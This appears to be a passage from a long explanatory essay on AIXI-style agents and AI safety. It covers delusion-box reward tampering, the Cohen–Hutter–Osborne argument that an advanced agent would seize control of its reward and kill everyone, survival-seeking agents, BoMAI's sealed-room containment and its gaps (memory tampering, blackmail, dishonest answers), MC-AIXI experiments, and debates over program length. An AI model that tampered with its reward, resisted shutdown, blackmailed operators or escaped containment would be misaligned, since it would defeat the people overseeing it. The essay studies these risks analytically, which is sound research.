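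An agent with a fixed goal, defined by what it observes, also uses the box if faking the observations is quicker than achieving the goal. The goal's value halves with every step of delay, so if the agent could fake success in 3 steps and achieve it in 10, it would use the box as soon as P exceeded 2^(3−10), or about 0.8 percent. An agent that tries to predict its own inputs uses the box to make them easy to predict.

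Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and inputs it writes itself can't rule out any about the world outside the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems doubtful as a safety recommendation, because an agent that wants to find out everything has no more concern for people than one that wants reward, and some of the experiments it could learn from would be terrible for people.

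The second half of the paper suggests that an agent with a delusion box would still interfere with people. In its model, the environment can read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to 0. The box can fake the reward while letting all other information through. The best possible reward maximizer then receives a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its code survives, so it behaves just like an agent whose only purpose is survival. Unlike a drug addict, it can still reason and see the world, including anyone who is about to switch it off.

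Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems, and they prove the equivalence only for the special case and for an agent that already knows its environment. They think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving similarly. Muehlhauser and Hibbard add that results of this kind do not require infinite computing power, so they also apply to computable agents. They also report Daniel Dewey's argument that an agent dependent on human users for its rewards will try to replace them with a mechanism that delivers rewards more reliably.

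### From tampering to catastrophe

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) traces the problem to an ambiguity in rewards. People send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and leave the agent to work out what. The agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent receives has also been sent.

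In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says that the paper identifies six assumptions. From these it follows that a sufficiently advanced agent, planning over the long term in an unknown environment, would cause everyone to die. In plain words, and as a reconstruction, the argument needs roughly the following:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, including hypotheses about how its rewards reach it.
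2. It understands what an experiment would cost and what it could learn, and acts accordingly.
3. It does not begin with a strong bias toward the interpretation its designers intended.
4. An experiment that separates the interpretations is cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. The agent can defeat people who try to stop it.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes how an agent's control of its reward would lead to everyone's death: the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. A reward signal is never perfectly secure, so an agent that cares only about reward can always use more energy to protect it.

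AIXI satisfies the first two premises almost by definition, since it considers all computable hypotheses and its equation includes the value of learning. Whether AIXI-tl satisfies them depends on how high its designers set its limits. The parcel example shows how much the third and fourth matter. A bias of 18 bits would be enough to prevent the experiment over a million cycles, and so would a credible threat of being switched off, unless the memory hypothesis were already very probable. The last two premises are claims about the physical world and about how well people can defend themselves, and a restrictive enough setup might make them false.

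Another dispute is over whether the agent wants reward at all, which the list assumes. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* includes the question "Is reward really the optimisation target?" Developers use rewards to adjust a neural network during training, but the trained network may end up pursuing something else that was correlated with reward. It could then understand that tampering would produce high reward but have no motive to do it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard make a similar point about people, most of whom avoid addictive drugs because they foresee that addiction would change their motives in ways they now consider bad.

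This is a good reason not to apply the argument directly to trained networks. The reason does not extend to AIXI-tl, because the pursuit of reward is written into its selection rule and no training takes place that could produce a different goal.

### Would the agent destroy itself first?

AIXI's equation places the agent outside its world. Every environment program takes the agent's actions as input, and nothing that happens in the environment can interrupt the calculation that chooses those actions. AIXI also cannot find an exact copy of itself among its hypotheses, because they are all computable and it is not. Critics conclude that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because it would not understand that its next action depends on that computer. If they are right about this "anvil problem", a physical version of AIXI might destroy itself long before it could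 threaten anyone.

The critics are right about the equation, but their conclusion doesn't quite follow. AIXI's hypotheses include a computable world in which the anvil falls and every later reward is 0 whatever the agent does, and AIXI's choices depend on how much weight that world has. The agent can't learn about fatal anvils from its own experience, but it could watch an anvil crush another computer, or a teacher could tell it what anvils do. AIXI-tl is slightly better off than AIXI because its own calculation is computable, so the environments that determine its scores can contain that calculation.

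Defenders of AIXI as a model of powerful AI doubt that anyone has shown that the anvil problem would affect a working approximation. A small change might also avoid the problem, which is to have the agent record the actions its hardware carried out, even when they differ from the ones it chose. If a knock on the casing then makes the machine act at random for a minute and the rewards drop, the agent can learn that knocks reduce reward before an anvil destroys it. This works only for damage that also comes in mild forms. The robot with the empty battery would still learn nothing, because it stops forever the first time its battery runs out.

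The anvil problem is a poor safeguard because an agent needs less self-knowledge to tamper with its reward than to survive. The operator, the keyboard and the cable that carry the reward to the agent's calculation are all ordinary parts of the environment. An agent could plan competently to control them without knowing what an anvil would do to its processor. It would be fragile, but it could do a lot of damage before it broke. Ring and Orseau's survival argument does not settle how likely this is, because it assumes that the agent's code is part of the environment.

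### Is the formalism about the wrong problem?

Some critics accept the mathematics of AIXI but question whether it models the right problem. In practice, they say, people use reward as a signal to get the behavior they want from a system. The theory leaves out those people and their intentions and treats reward as the whole goal, so the agents it describes have no reason to work out what the signal was meant to convey. These critics would instead model the problem as an assistance game, in which a person and an agent pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is. The agent then treats the person's rewards, words and gestures as evidence about that goal.

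The critics point out that developers currently train a model on an enormous amount of human text first, and then use rewards over short episodes, through a channel that is relatively hard for the model to reach. Training on text makes it easier to predict how the model will interpret a reward, and short episodes make it easier for people to judge whether the model deserved one. Developers use this method because it gets them useful behavior, so they would have little reason to switch to one that made the reward signal stop working.

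The objection is strong against anyone who treats AIXI as a forecast of what AI companies will build. It also weakens the third premise of the 2022 argument, because a model trained on human text might have the bias toward the intended interpretation that the premise denies. An agent can know that its information about people arrives through hardware and still learn what they want, just as humans learn what other people want through their eyes and ears.

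It is less reassuring if somebody finds a short, fast descendant of AIXI-tl. Such a program would not have learned from human text and would maximize the number it was given. People might well notice that their reward signal had stopped working, but perhaps only once the agent was capable enough to tamper with it. It is also not obvious that an assistance game removes the ambiguity. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about several approaches, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's goals from behavior.

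### Boxed Myopic AI

One way to keep a reward maximizer from seizing power is to set things up so that power doesn't bring it reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed a variant of AIXI called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). They extended the work in their 2021 paper.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. Time is divided into episodes with a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize the reward of the current episode only. The operator can press a button to leave, but the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The episode's rewards are therefore fixed before anything BoMAI has written can affect the outside world,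 so a plan to take over the world would not increase them.

Learning by trial and error can also be dangerous. An agent trying to rule out every strange hypothesis about its rewards might have to try some catastrophic actions to check that they don't produce reward. BoMAI therefore leaves exploration to a human mentor, who chooses all the actions in some episodes. It is more likely to call on the mentor when it expects to gain more information from doing so. The paper proves that the probability of calling on the mentor falls toward zero and that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true description of the world and the mentor's true way of acting. Considering hypotheses this detailed makes the agent too slow to be practical, because it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

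#### The memory cell again

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument from the sealed room. An episode's rewards are stored in a computer, and somebody could alter them later. BoMAI might adopt the hypothesis that its reward is the number in storage, not the number the operator gave. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changed the memory. As in the parcel example, both hypotheses fit all the data if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

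The proposed solution is a prior (the weights that hypotheses have before any evidence) that favors the harmless hypothesis. Each world-model is a program with two working memories. During an episode, it can use only the one with a fixed size of ℓ cells. The other is unlimited but available only between episodes. The prior multiplies a model's weight by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode can postpone all calculations about it until the episode ends. A model in which the reward depends on what BoMAI's actions cause outside has to track those events during the episode, which presumably takes more cells. With β = 0.01, a model that needs three extra cells starts with a millionth of the other's weight, and that ratio stays the same as long as both models fit the data equally well.

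Cohen and colleagues changed the penalty in 2021 to also count a program's internal states. Doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a memory cell, so a program could otherwise have avoided the penalty by storing information in its states.

They call a world-model benign if, roughly, the rewards of an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. The safety theorem is

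$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\,\exists\, i_0 \;\; \forall\, i > i_0 : \; \hat{\nu}^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\,\right] = 1$$

where $i$ counts the episodes and $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$ is the world-model that BoMAI considers most probable when episode $i$ begins. In words, by making β small enough, one can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models as close to 1 as one likes.

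BoMAI's favorite model eventually becomes accurate about everything BoMAI will actually experience. With a severe enough penalty, it also eventually uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate model does. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than that, so the favorite model must eventually be benign.

#### How much the theorem is worth

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about memory, and the evidence for that assumption is weak. For ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard, Cohen and colleagues compared the size of each environment with the size of the smallest neural network that performed above the median. Larger environments tended to need larger networks, from 8 units in the widest layer for a pendulum described by 3 numbers to 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24. But two of the walking tasks had descriptions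 of the same size, and their networks had 400 and 1,600 units. A proper test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. Cohen and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter.

Another serious limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that BoMAI will eventually be safe, and gives no date by which this will happen. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that because BoMAI never sees the outside world directly, it will learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it understands that world well enough to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but it's a guess about the order in which a very unfamiliar kind of agent would learn things.

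A stronger penalty also weakens the guarantee of competence, even as it strengthens the safety guarantee. The proof's upper bound on total exploration is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true world-model. If that model needs 1,000 cells and β is 0.01, the penalty multiplies its weight by 10^−2,000, so the bound grows by a factor of 10^2,000. BoMAI might learn far faster than the bound implies.

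An agent without ambitions can still be dishonest. BoMAI gets its reward for convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people could discover the errors and improve their questions. That seems too relaxed if somebody acts on a wrong answer about, say, a new drug. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it received a high reward, and it would have no reason to prevent the damage afterwards. They reply that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after he left the room.

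#### A short program in an expensive room

BoMAI makes the program only a little longer. It adds a limit on the number of steps over which the agent adds up its reward, a definition of the two-memory machine, the penalty β and a rule for when to ask the mentor. A programmer could probably write all of this in about one more page, and none of it describes human values. The claim that any safe agent must have a much longer description, because it has to contain human values, therefore needs at least an exception for agents that are safe because they have no use for the outside world.

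The extra requirements are outside the program. The 2021 paper's room design puts the operator in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another vacuum, a second concrete box and a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, so that the operator can read the screen but cannot take the machine apart. It runs a formally verified operating system and has no connection to the outside. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford the whole setup.

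The same program in an ordinary office with a network cable would have no such guarantee, because events outside could then affect the reward of the current episode. They also describe a variant of BoMAI that receives no reward and instead tries to give the operator information that improves his predictions. Without the box, they write, this variant would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something better at predicting. Someone who copied BoMAI's code could also undo its short-sightedness by raising the number of steps in an episode, a change of a few bits. A procedure that generates programs and scores them on rewards would not favor short episodes, and it could not produce the room, which is not part of the program.

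### Caution and other repairs

Another approach is to make the agent cautious wherever it runs. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent that considers a set of plausible world-models and rates each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. In the parcel example with 1,000 cycles left, sorting is worth 800 under both hypotheses. The experiment is worth 1,000 under the memory hypothesis but only 799.2 under the task hypothesis. A pessimistic agent therefore rates the experiment at 799.2 and keeps sorting, even if it thinks the memory hypothesis is far more likely.

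The code for this is little more than a rule for choosing the set and an instruction to take the minimum. The protection lasts only while the task hypothesis stays in the set, so a designer has to decide how improbable a model may become before the agent ignores it. The agent may drop the task hypothesis if the set is too small, but if it is too large, almost every new action looks disastrous under some model. Pessimism also discourages exploration, so this agent, like BoMAI, needs a mentor, though it does not need a sealed room. The mentor's example has to be safe to follow, because the agent relies on it for everything it avoids trying on its own.

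Cohen and colleagues also discuss imitation learning, in which a system copies what people do, and quantilization, in which it picks at random from the better options that a trusted source might choose. Both reduce the pressure to find an extreme plan, but both need data or people to supply the ordinary behavior. A short program doesn't contain that behavior, so the program's length in bits doesn't include it.

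Other proposals change what the agent maximizes. Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe Hibbard's 2012 result that an agent can avoid wireheading if it has some knowledge of its environment in advance and its designers define its goal in terms of its internal model of the world rather than a reward signal. The parcel sorter's goal would then depend on the parcels themselves, and writing a false number into a memory cell would not move them. Such a goal is hard to specify for an agent like AIXI because its models are arbitrary programs in which nothing is labeled "parcel", let alone "person". The designer would have to supply a way of recognizing such things in whatever model the agent learns. Dewey's proposed agents, which learn initially unknown preferences, need something similar, because their designers have to specify what counts as evidence about those preferences. Unlike an episode limit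 or a minimum over models, such a specification could be long, and nobody knows how to write it yet.

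## MC-AIXI: a small AIXI program that runs

Anyone can download and run MC-AIXI, whereas AIXI-tl and BoMAI exist only on paper. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng et al., 2009) presented MC-AIXI as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Until then, it had been unclear whether the theory could lead to practical programs.

MC-AIXI replaces AIXI's sum over all environment programs with an average over a much smaller set of models, computed by context-tree weighting. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of an action from a sample of simulated futures.

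### Predicting with context trees

A context tree predicts the next bit of a sequence from the most recent bits. Nobody knows in advance how far back the agent needs to look, so MC-AIXI averages the predictions of all trees up to some maximum depth and gives larger trees less weight. Solomonoff's method averages over programs in the same way, giving longer programs less weight.

With a maximum depth of 1, there are only two trees. The memoryless tree ignores the past, while the one-bit tree keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. Both start with a weight of 1/2. After counting a zeros and b ones, a tree assigns a probability of (b + ½)/(a + b + 1) to the next bit being 1.

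Suppose the sequence so far is 010101010, and the first bit serves only as context. The memoryless tree's counts are four zeros and four ones, so it gives the next bit a 50 percent probability of being 1. In the one-bit tree, a 1 has followed a 0 four times out of four, so the probability is 4.5/5, or 90 percent. The one-bit tree also predicted the earlier bits better, giving the whole sequence a probability 70 times higher. Its prediction therefore gets 70 times the weight, and the combined probability is (70 × 0.9 + 0.5)/71, or about 89 percent.

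The number of trees grows very fast with depth, from 5 of depth 2 or less to 677 of depth 4 or less and 458,330 of depth 5 or less. Context-tree weighting computes the exact average over all of them by keeping counts in one large tree and combining them from the bottom up. At depth 5, each new bit changes the counts at only six points of that tree.

The drawback of this faster method is that it needs a lot of data to learn some simple patterns. For example, in a stream of random bits, every so often a bit might copy the one 20 places earlier. A one-line program can express this rule. A context tree reads backwards from the latest bit, so it has to branch on the 19 bits in between before it reaches the copied one. That makes 2^20 cases, about a million, and the tree has to learn each from its own data. If the copied bit is 30 places back, there are about a billion cases.

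### Planning by sampling

Exhaustive planning is as infeasible as enumerating programs. In the version of Pacman that Veness and colleagues used, the agent has 4 possible actions and 65,536 possible observations. Looking four cycles ahead would require considering about 5 × 10^21 combinations of actions and observations, even ignoring rewards. MC-AIXI typically simulated 500 futures instead. In each simulation, it picks actions, draws observations and rewards at random from its context trees, and adds up the rewards. It then averages the totals for each possible first action.

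The search spends more simulations on actions that look good, but keeps checking the others. At each point it tries the action a with the highest value of

$$\hat{V}(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T(a)}}$$

where $\hat{V}(a)$ is the average result of a so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, T is the total number of simulations that have reached this point, T(a) is the number that tried a, and C is a constant. Suppose the left button has averaged 0.6 over 80 simulations and the right button 0.5 over 20. With C = 1 the scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the next simulation tries the right button. With C = 0.1 they are 0.62 and 0.55, and it tries the left again. With enough simulations, the averages converge on the values that exhaustive planning would give for the same model.

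Unlike AIXI, MC-AIXI can't look far enough ahead to rely on the value of learning as a reason to explore, so its programmers made it choose some actions at random. In Pacman, it acted randomly almost all the time at first, and it still did so about 37 percent of the time after 100,000 cycles.

### What it learned to play

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. The table gives the resources the agent needed to play eight of them optimally or almost optimally. The researchers measured its scores over 5,000 further cycles without random exploration.

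| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Tiger, with a chair to get up from | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
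| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

MC-AIXI took five million cycles to reach the best possible average in Kuhn poker, a game with a three-card deck. Against the opponent in the experiment, that average is 1/18, or about 0.056. Tic-tac-toe took half a million moves against an opponent who moved at random, on a board with at most 19,683 arrangements of marks. MC-AIXI still did as well as or better than the two other general learning programs in the comparison.

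On most of these problems, a simpler planner that compared only the possible first actions and simulated the rest at random scored almost as well as MC-AIXI. The clear exception was the tiger game with the chair, where the simpler planner lost 0.97 per cycle while MC-AIXI gained 3.97. In that game, the agent has to listen for the tiger while sitting, then stand up, then open a door. So the experiments mostly tested learning, and only this game gives much evidence about planning.

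Pacman was the hardest problem, with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could sense only the walls next to it. It could see ghosts and food only in a straight line, and could smell nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Its scores improved with more experience and more search, which made Veness and colleagues optimistic about larger computers. They also wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect this version to cope with real images or sound.

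### Is computing power all that is missing?

Forum users drew opposite conclusions from these results. Some saw a general agent that already worked, though very inefficiently, and thought that a planet's worth of computing power would make it superhuman. A contributor who had written an implementation suspected that even this would be too little, but blamed two technical faults. Context trees are bad at connecting events with a lot of noise between them, and the search tries every action at least once, which works poorly when there are very many. This contributor thought that somebody might find a better predictor, which would take MC-AIXI from winning at Pacman to winning robot-fighting contests on an ordinary laptop. At about that level it might begin to threaten people's safety.

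The critics replied that one can describe any hard problem as an easy one plus the difference between them. One of them proposed a program that would raise the dead by looping over every possible brain. Nobody would say that this program already works and only needs to be more efficient. Supporters answered that MC-AIXI had reduced general intelligence to predicting sequences, where people can measure progress by how well a program compresses data. The critics thought this did not address the hard part, which is finding good hypotheses about a world that is not far simpler than the machine.

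In a related discussion, a user who had tested MC-AIXI complained that a hundred years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would not enable it to tell two faces apart in photographs. One of the program's authors agreed about the faces. He said that with a reasonable amount of data the program can exploit only very simple structure, and that without such structure it does little better than learning by rote. He thought a century of Moore's law would improve the program significantly but never bring it anywhere near the power of Solomonoff induction, and he expected progress to be very incremental.

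The copying rule shows why data matters so much. A century of doublings every two years would multiply computing power by 2^50, or about 10^15. That would be more than enough to run deeper trees, since the time per bit grows only in proportion to the depth. But to learn a rule that reaches 30 bits back, a tree would still need data from about a billion different contexts, and a robot that received one bit per second would take 34 years to collect that many bits. More computing power also produces more data in a simulated game, because the game runs faster, but it usually doesn't in the physical world. Extra planning simulations don't help either if the model is wrong, because they only bring the agent closer to the best plan for the world its trees describe.

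So the claim that only computing power is missing is much closer to true for AIXI-tl than for MC-AIXI. Given high enough limits and an impossible amount of time, AIXI-tl could select a program that recognizes faces. MC-AIXI is fast because its designers left out nearly all such programs. It runs on an ordinary computer, and it is general in form, since the same code learns poker and Pacman without being told the rules. But it isn't very capable. Its code is small, though perhaps not as small as people imagine. A forum user who compiled it got a 3-megabyte file, nearly all of it mathematical libraries. That is 24 million bits, a thousand times as many as in a page of 3,000 characters, although nobody had tried to make the file short.

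Later work on AIXI agents ran into the same difficulty. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter wrote that the MC-AIXI tests were the only earlier non-trivial experiments on AIXI. They wanted to give their agents a list of all possible small grid worlds, but with just two kinds of tile, a 6 × 6 grid has 2^36 versions, about 70 billion, too many to store. They solved this with a model made for grid worlds, which is fast because it contains knowledge about grids. This fits Hutter's concession that practical agents would need special-purpose methods, although Aslanides and colleagues did not intend their agents to be practical.

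The supporters were right that somebody could replace the predictor and keep the rest of the design. According to Quarel, a forum contributor, researchers have recently tried to build practical approximations of AIXI with deep learning instead of context trees. The developer's announcement *Even better Open-source AIT Software* describes a version of MC-AIXI that runs in a web browser on a single processor thread, alongside a newer and much faster agent called AIQI.

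### Language models as approximations

One researcher who studies the safety of AIXI variants has claimed that large language models are the best approximation of AIXI known, although nobody designed them from Hutter's equation. The argument is based on how developers train them. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and training penalizes it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Solomonoff induction solves the same prediction problem. The argument covers at most the predictive half of AIXI, because a model trained only to predict text does not choose actions to maximize reward.

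In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove that training approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs, if one interprets reducing prediction error as reducing program length. The forum post *Proof idea* sketches a related argument. It treats ideal Bayesian learning on certain neural networks as Solomonoff induction restricted to programs with limited length, running time and memory, and treats ordinary training as an approximation of this learning that takes less compute.

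In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the claim, arguing that the training objective only rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data and does not require an average over programs. They also say that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument constructs a computable substitute for Solomonoff's weighting and assumes that the two are close. If so, the proof assumes much of what people wanted it to establish.

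*LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff* reports a one-week project from 2025 that tested GPT-2 models on 10,000 binary sequences, each the output of a randomly chosen program. The models had been trained only on ordinary text, but they predicted the sequences far better than context-tree models trained on 10,000 other sequences of the same kind. MC-AIXI uses context trees to make its predictions. The GPT-2 models also came close to a network trained specifically for the task, though that network had received only about a tenth of its usual training. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better, and the author remained unsure whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work.

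Zenil and colleagues tested 26 newer models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters each, on sequences from a known set of programs. They compared each model with the simple counting rule that MC-AIXI also uses. An average of predictors that gives this rule a weight of 0.10 assigns every sequence at least a tenth of the probability the rule does, so it can trail the rule by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, the best model trailed the rule by 4.5 bits and the median model by 36.5 bits, which means the median model's probability was about 100 billion times smaller than the rule's.

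This is good evidence that most of these models do not behave like such an average. It is weaker evidence against the best ones, because 0.10 is a partly arbitrary choice. Over 256 symbols, three models settled at a gap of 7 to 13 bits, which an average could also produce if it gave the counting rule a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. The guarantee also has to hold for every sequence, so a model can violate it and still predict well on average, as GPT-2 did. Zenil and colleagues consider frontier systems such as Fable and Astra better candidates, because they think these are no longer purely statistical models.

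AIXI Labs, a safety organization, believes that agents which keep learning from rewards over long periods come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. This claim is about agents, not text predictors, and AIXI Labs admits that it needs to be made more rigorous. The organization's open questions include how limits on computation and model size affect an agent's preference for simple explanations.

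### Which program is the short one?

If a language model counts as an approximation of AIXI, it is unclear whether it counts as a short one. The program that trains it can be fairly simple, but the trained model is huge. A model with 35 billion learned numbers, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 140 billion bits, or nearly 6 million pages of 3,000 characters. Its Kolmogorov complexity could be lower, because one can describe the model as the output of the training program. But that description has to include the training text, because the program would produce a different model without it.

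MC-AIXI grows in the same way. It starts with empty trees, and each cycle in Pacman adds at most about 2,600 points to them, usually far fewer. After long training, most of its information is in the trees and very little is in the code.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this kind of growth. *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff* cites Shane Legg's argument that a predictor must be complex to learn complex sequences. For any computable predictor, a slightly longer program can run it and always output the opposite of the bit it predicts is more likely. Every short predictor therefore fails on some sequence only slightly more complex than itself, so no short, computable program can learn everything. These sequences are contrived, though, and the argument doesn't prove that a short program must fail on photographs or speech.

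For the worry about automated search, "short" should describe the training program, because that is what a search would have to find. Any estimate of what that program needs to run must then include the training computation and the data. The finished model answers quickly only because the training has already been done, so its speed should not be attributed to the short training program. A lone researcher who found a better page of training code would still need the data and the computers to turn it into a capable agent. How much data or computation a better page could save is unknown, and neither MC-AIXI nor today's language models provide enough evidence to determine it.

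## A program that lists other programs and tests them for intelligence

In a forum discussion about the length of the simplest possible superintelligence, one contributor used a thought experiment to propose an upper limit. In it, a program lists all possible programs, shortest first, and tests each one with hard questions until one answers well enough to count as superintelligent. The contributor saw no reason for this search program to be longer than a megabyte, and thought it would probably be much shorter. Running it for long enough would produce a superintelligence, so the search program is itself a description of one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a superintelligence would then be at most about 8 million bits.

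The reasoning holds if at least one program is superintelligent and the test can recognize it. But it limits only the length of the program's description. If the first program to pass were a billion bits long, its Kolmogorov complexity would still be under 8 million bits, because the searching program would eventually print it. That would take a very long time, since blind enumeration can't get through even the programs that fit on a page. The argument therefore supports the claim that general agents can have short descriptions, but not that a short agent can be fast or that anyone could find one this way.

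### What the test has to do

Another participant asked how a short program could pose hard questions without being able to answer them. One solution is to ask what will happen in the next ten seconds and then wait. Another is to use problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, such as factoring the large numbers used in RSA encryption. The contributor who proposed the search pointed out that this advantage disappears if computing time is unlimited, because a program that can check answers can also try them all. The test therefore needs a time limit, or a very short program that tries every answer would pass.

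A time limit doesn't exclude lookup tables. Suppose the test has 100 questions with answers of 1,000 bits each. A program that contains the right answers is a little over 100,000 bits long and passes at once. Nobody has to write this table, because the search lists every string of bits, including this one. If the shortest real superintelligence is longer than the table, the search will return the table.

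Raising the number of questions from 100 to a million solves this problem. The change adds only about 13 bits to the searching program but makes the table a billion bits long. A short program could regenerate the answers by brute force, but not within the time limit.

Making the questions broad enough is harder. If they are all about factoring, the search will return a good factoring program. Most questions whose answers can be checked quickly and reliably come from mathematics and computing, but the abilities that would make an agent dangerous include persuading people and making long-term plans. Predictions about real events cover more subjects, but the search then has to wait for the events. A good test might fit in a megabyte, which is over 300 pages of 3,000 characters, but nobody in the discussion wrote one.

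Some participants thought that an even shorter description might exist. If the laws and starting conditions of our universe fit into 1,000 bits, as some people suspect, a program of about that length could simulate the universe, including every superintelligence that arises in it. A critic replied that it can take more information to describe one apple than all the apples in the world. The superintelligence still has to be found within the simulation, and specifying where it is might take as many bits as describing it directly. The number of bits depends on how common superintelligences are. If AIs filled the universe for most of its history, a few bits would be enough to locate one.

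### Competence and human values

The forum discussion then turned to friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals agree with human welfare. The contributor agreed that a test for friendliness could be much longer than a test for intelligence, and suggested the total information in all human brains as an upper limit on its length. A critic objected that brains are only data, and that the searching program would also need a definition of what it means for an AI to take its goals from those brains, which would add to the length.

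The contributor conceded the point but thought the limit would probably hold anyway, because someone could use the data to create software copies of people and let them work out the definition. The critic called this an optimistic prediction about what people can achieve, not an upper limit. Other participants hoped for something much shorter, since an AI might need only enough information to identify human beings and could then learn their values by studying them. One suggested the complexity of a single averaged brain, but nobody could explain how to average people who want different things.

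A writer on AI safety has since claimed that competence is simple and human values are complex, so fewer possible programs are good than are smart. In its most general form, competence means searching through the possible actions and taking the one that scores highest on some measure, which is easy to specify formally. The writer describes human values as a mess of overlapping and conflicting drives, and would be shocked if they could be specified in a handful of pages.

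In a search ordered by length, each extra bit doubles the number of candidate programs. If the shortest friendly superintelligence were 100 bits longer than the shortest superintelligence of any kind, the search would have to go through about 10^30 times as many programs to reach the friendly one. A search that tested only for intelligence would stop at the shorter program.

One reply is that a goal can be short even if it refers to something complicated. A competent agent has to learn a good deal about people anyway, so a designer might need to add only the instruction to care about what people want. What matters then is how long that instruction is, given everything the agent already knows, and nobody has measured this. A safe agent also doesn't necessarily need human values, as BoMAI, the boxed agent with short episodes, illustrates.

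Other critics doubt that program length is a useful guide to real AI. One of them knows of no case in which the complexity of code predicted how a machine-learning system would behave. Of the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, so simply counting functions suggests that networks should almost never generalize. They do generalize, which suggests that such counts leave out something important about how training works. The writer who made the general claim accepts that the difficulty of achieving goodness in practice matters more than the length of a program for it, and that real implementations of competence may have many interacting parts. The claim is therefore most convincing for a search that goes through programs in order of length, which nobody can carry out on a useful scale.

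### Legg's theorem: powerful predictors must be complex

In 2006 Shane Legg proved a result that seems at first to contradict the whole idea of a short general agent. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, he considers predictors that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. Let P_n be the set of predictors that can learn every computable sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most n bits. Legg's theorem is

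$$p \in P_n \;\Rightarrow\; K(p) > n - c,$$

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. A predictor that can learn everything up to a million bits of complexity has to be about a million bits long itself.

The proof uses the contrary sequence from the previous section, which the predictor cannot learn and whose program is only c bits longer than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, the contrary sequence must have a complexity of more than n bits, so the predictor's complexity must be more than n − c bits.

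The theorem is about learning every sequence up to a certain complexity, so one participant in the forum discussion was wrong to conclude from it that a predictor has to be at least as complex as the universe it predicts. A single complex sequence can be easy to predict. Legg's example is a long random string followed by zeros forever, which a program that always predicts 0 will eventually get right. He also proves that some individual sequences require a complex predictor, but these are practically impossible to compute.

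#### Why AIXI-tl can still be short

Legg shows that one short, fixed predictor can learn to predict every sequence whose nth bit some program can compute in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, discards those that disagree with what it has seen, and uses the first remaining program to predict the next bit. Eventually it settles on a correct program.

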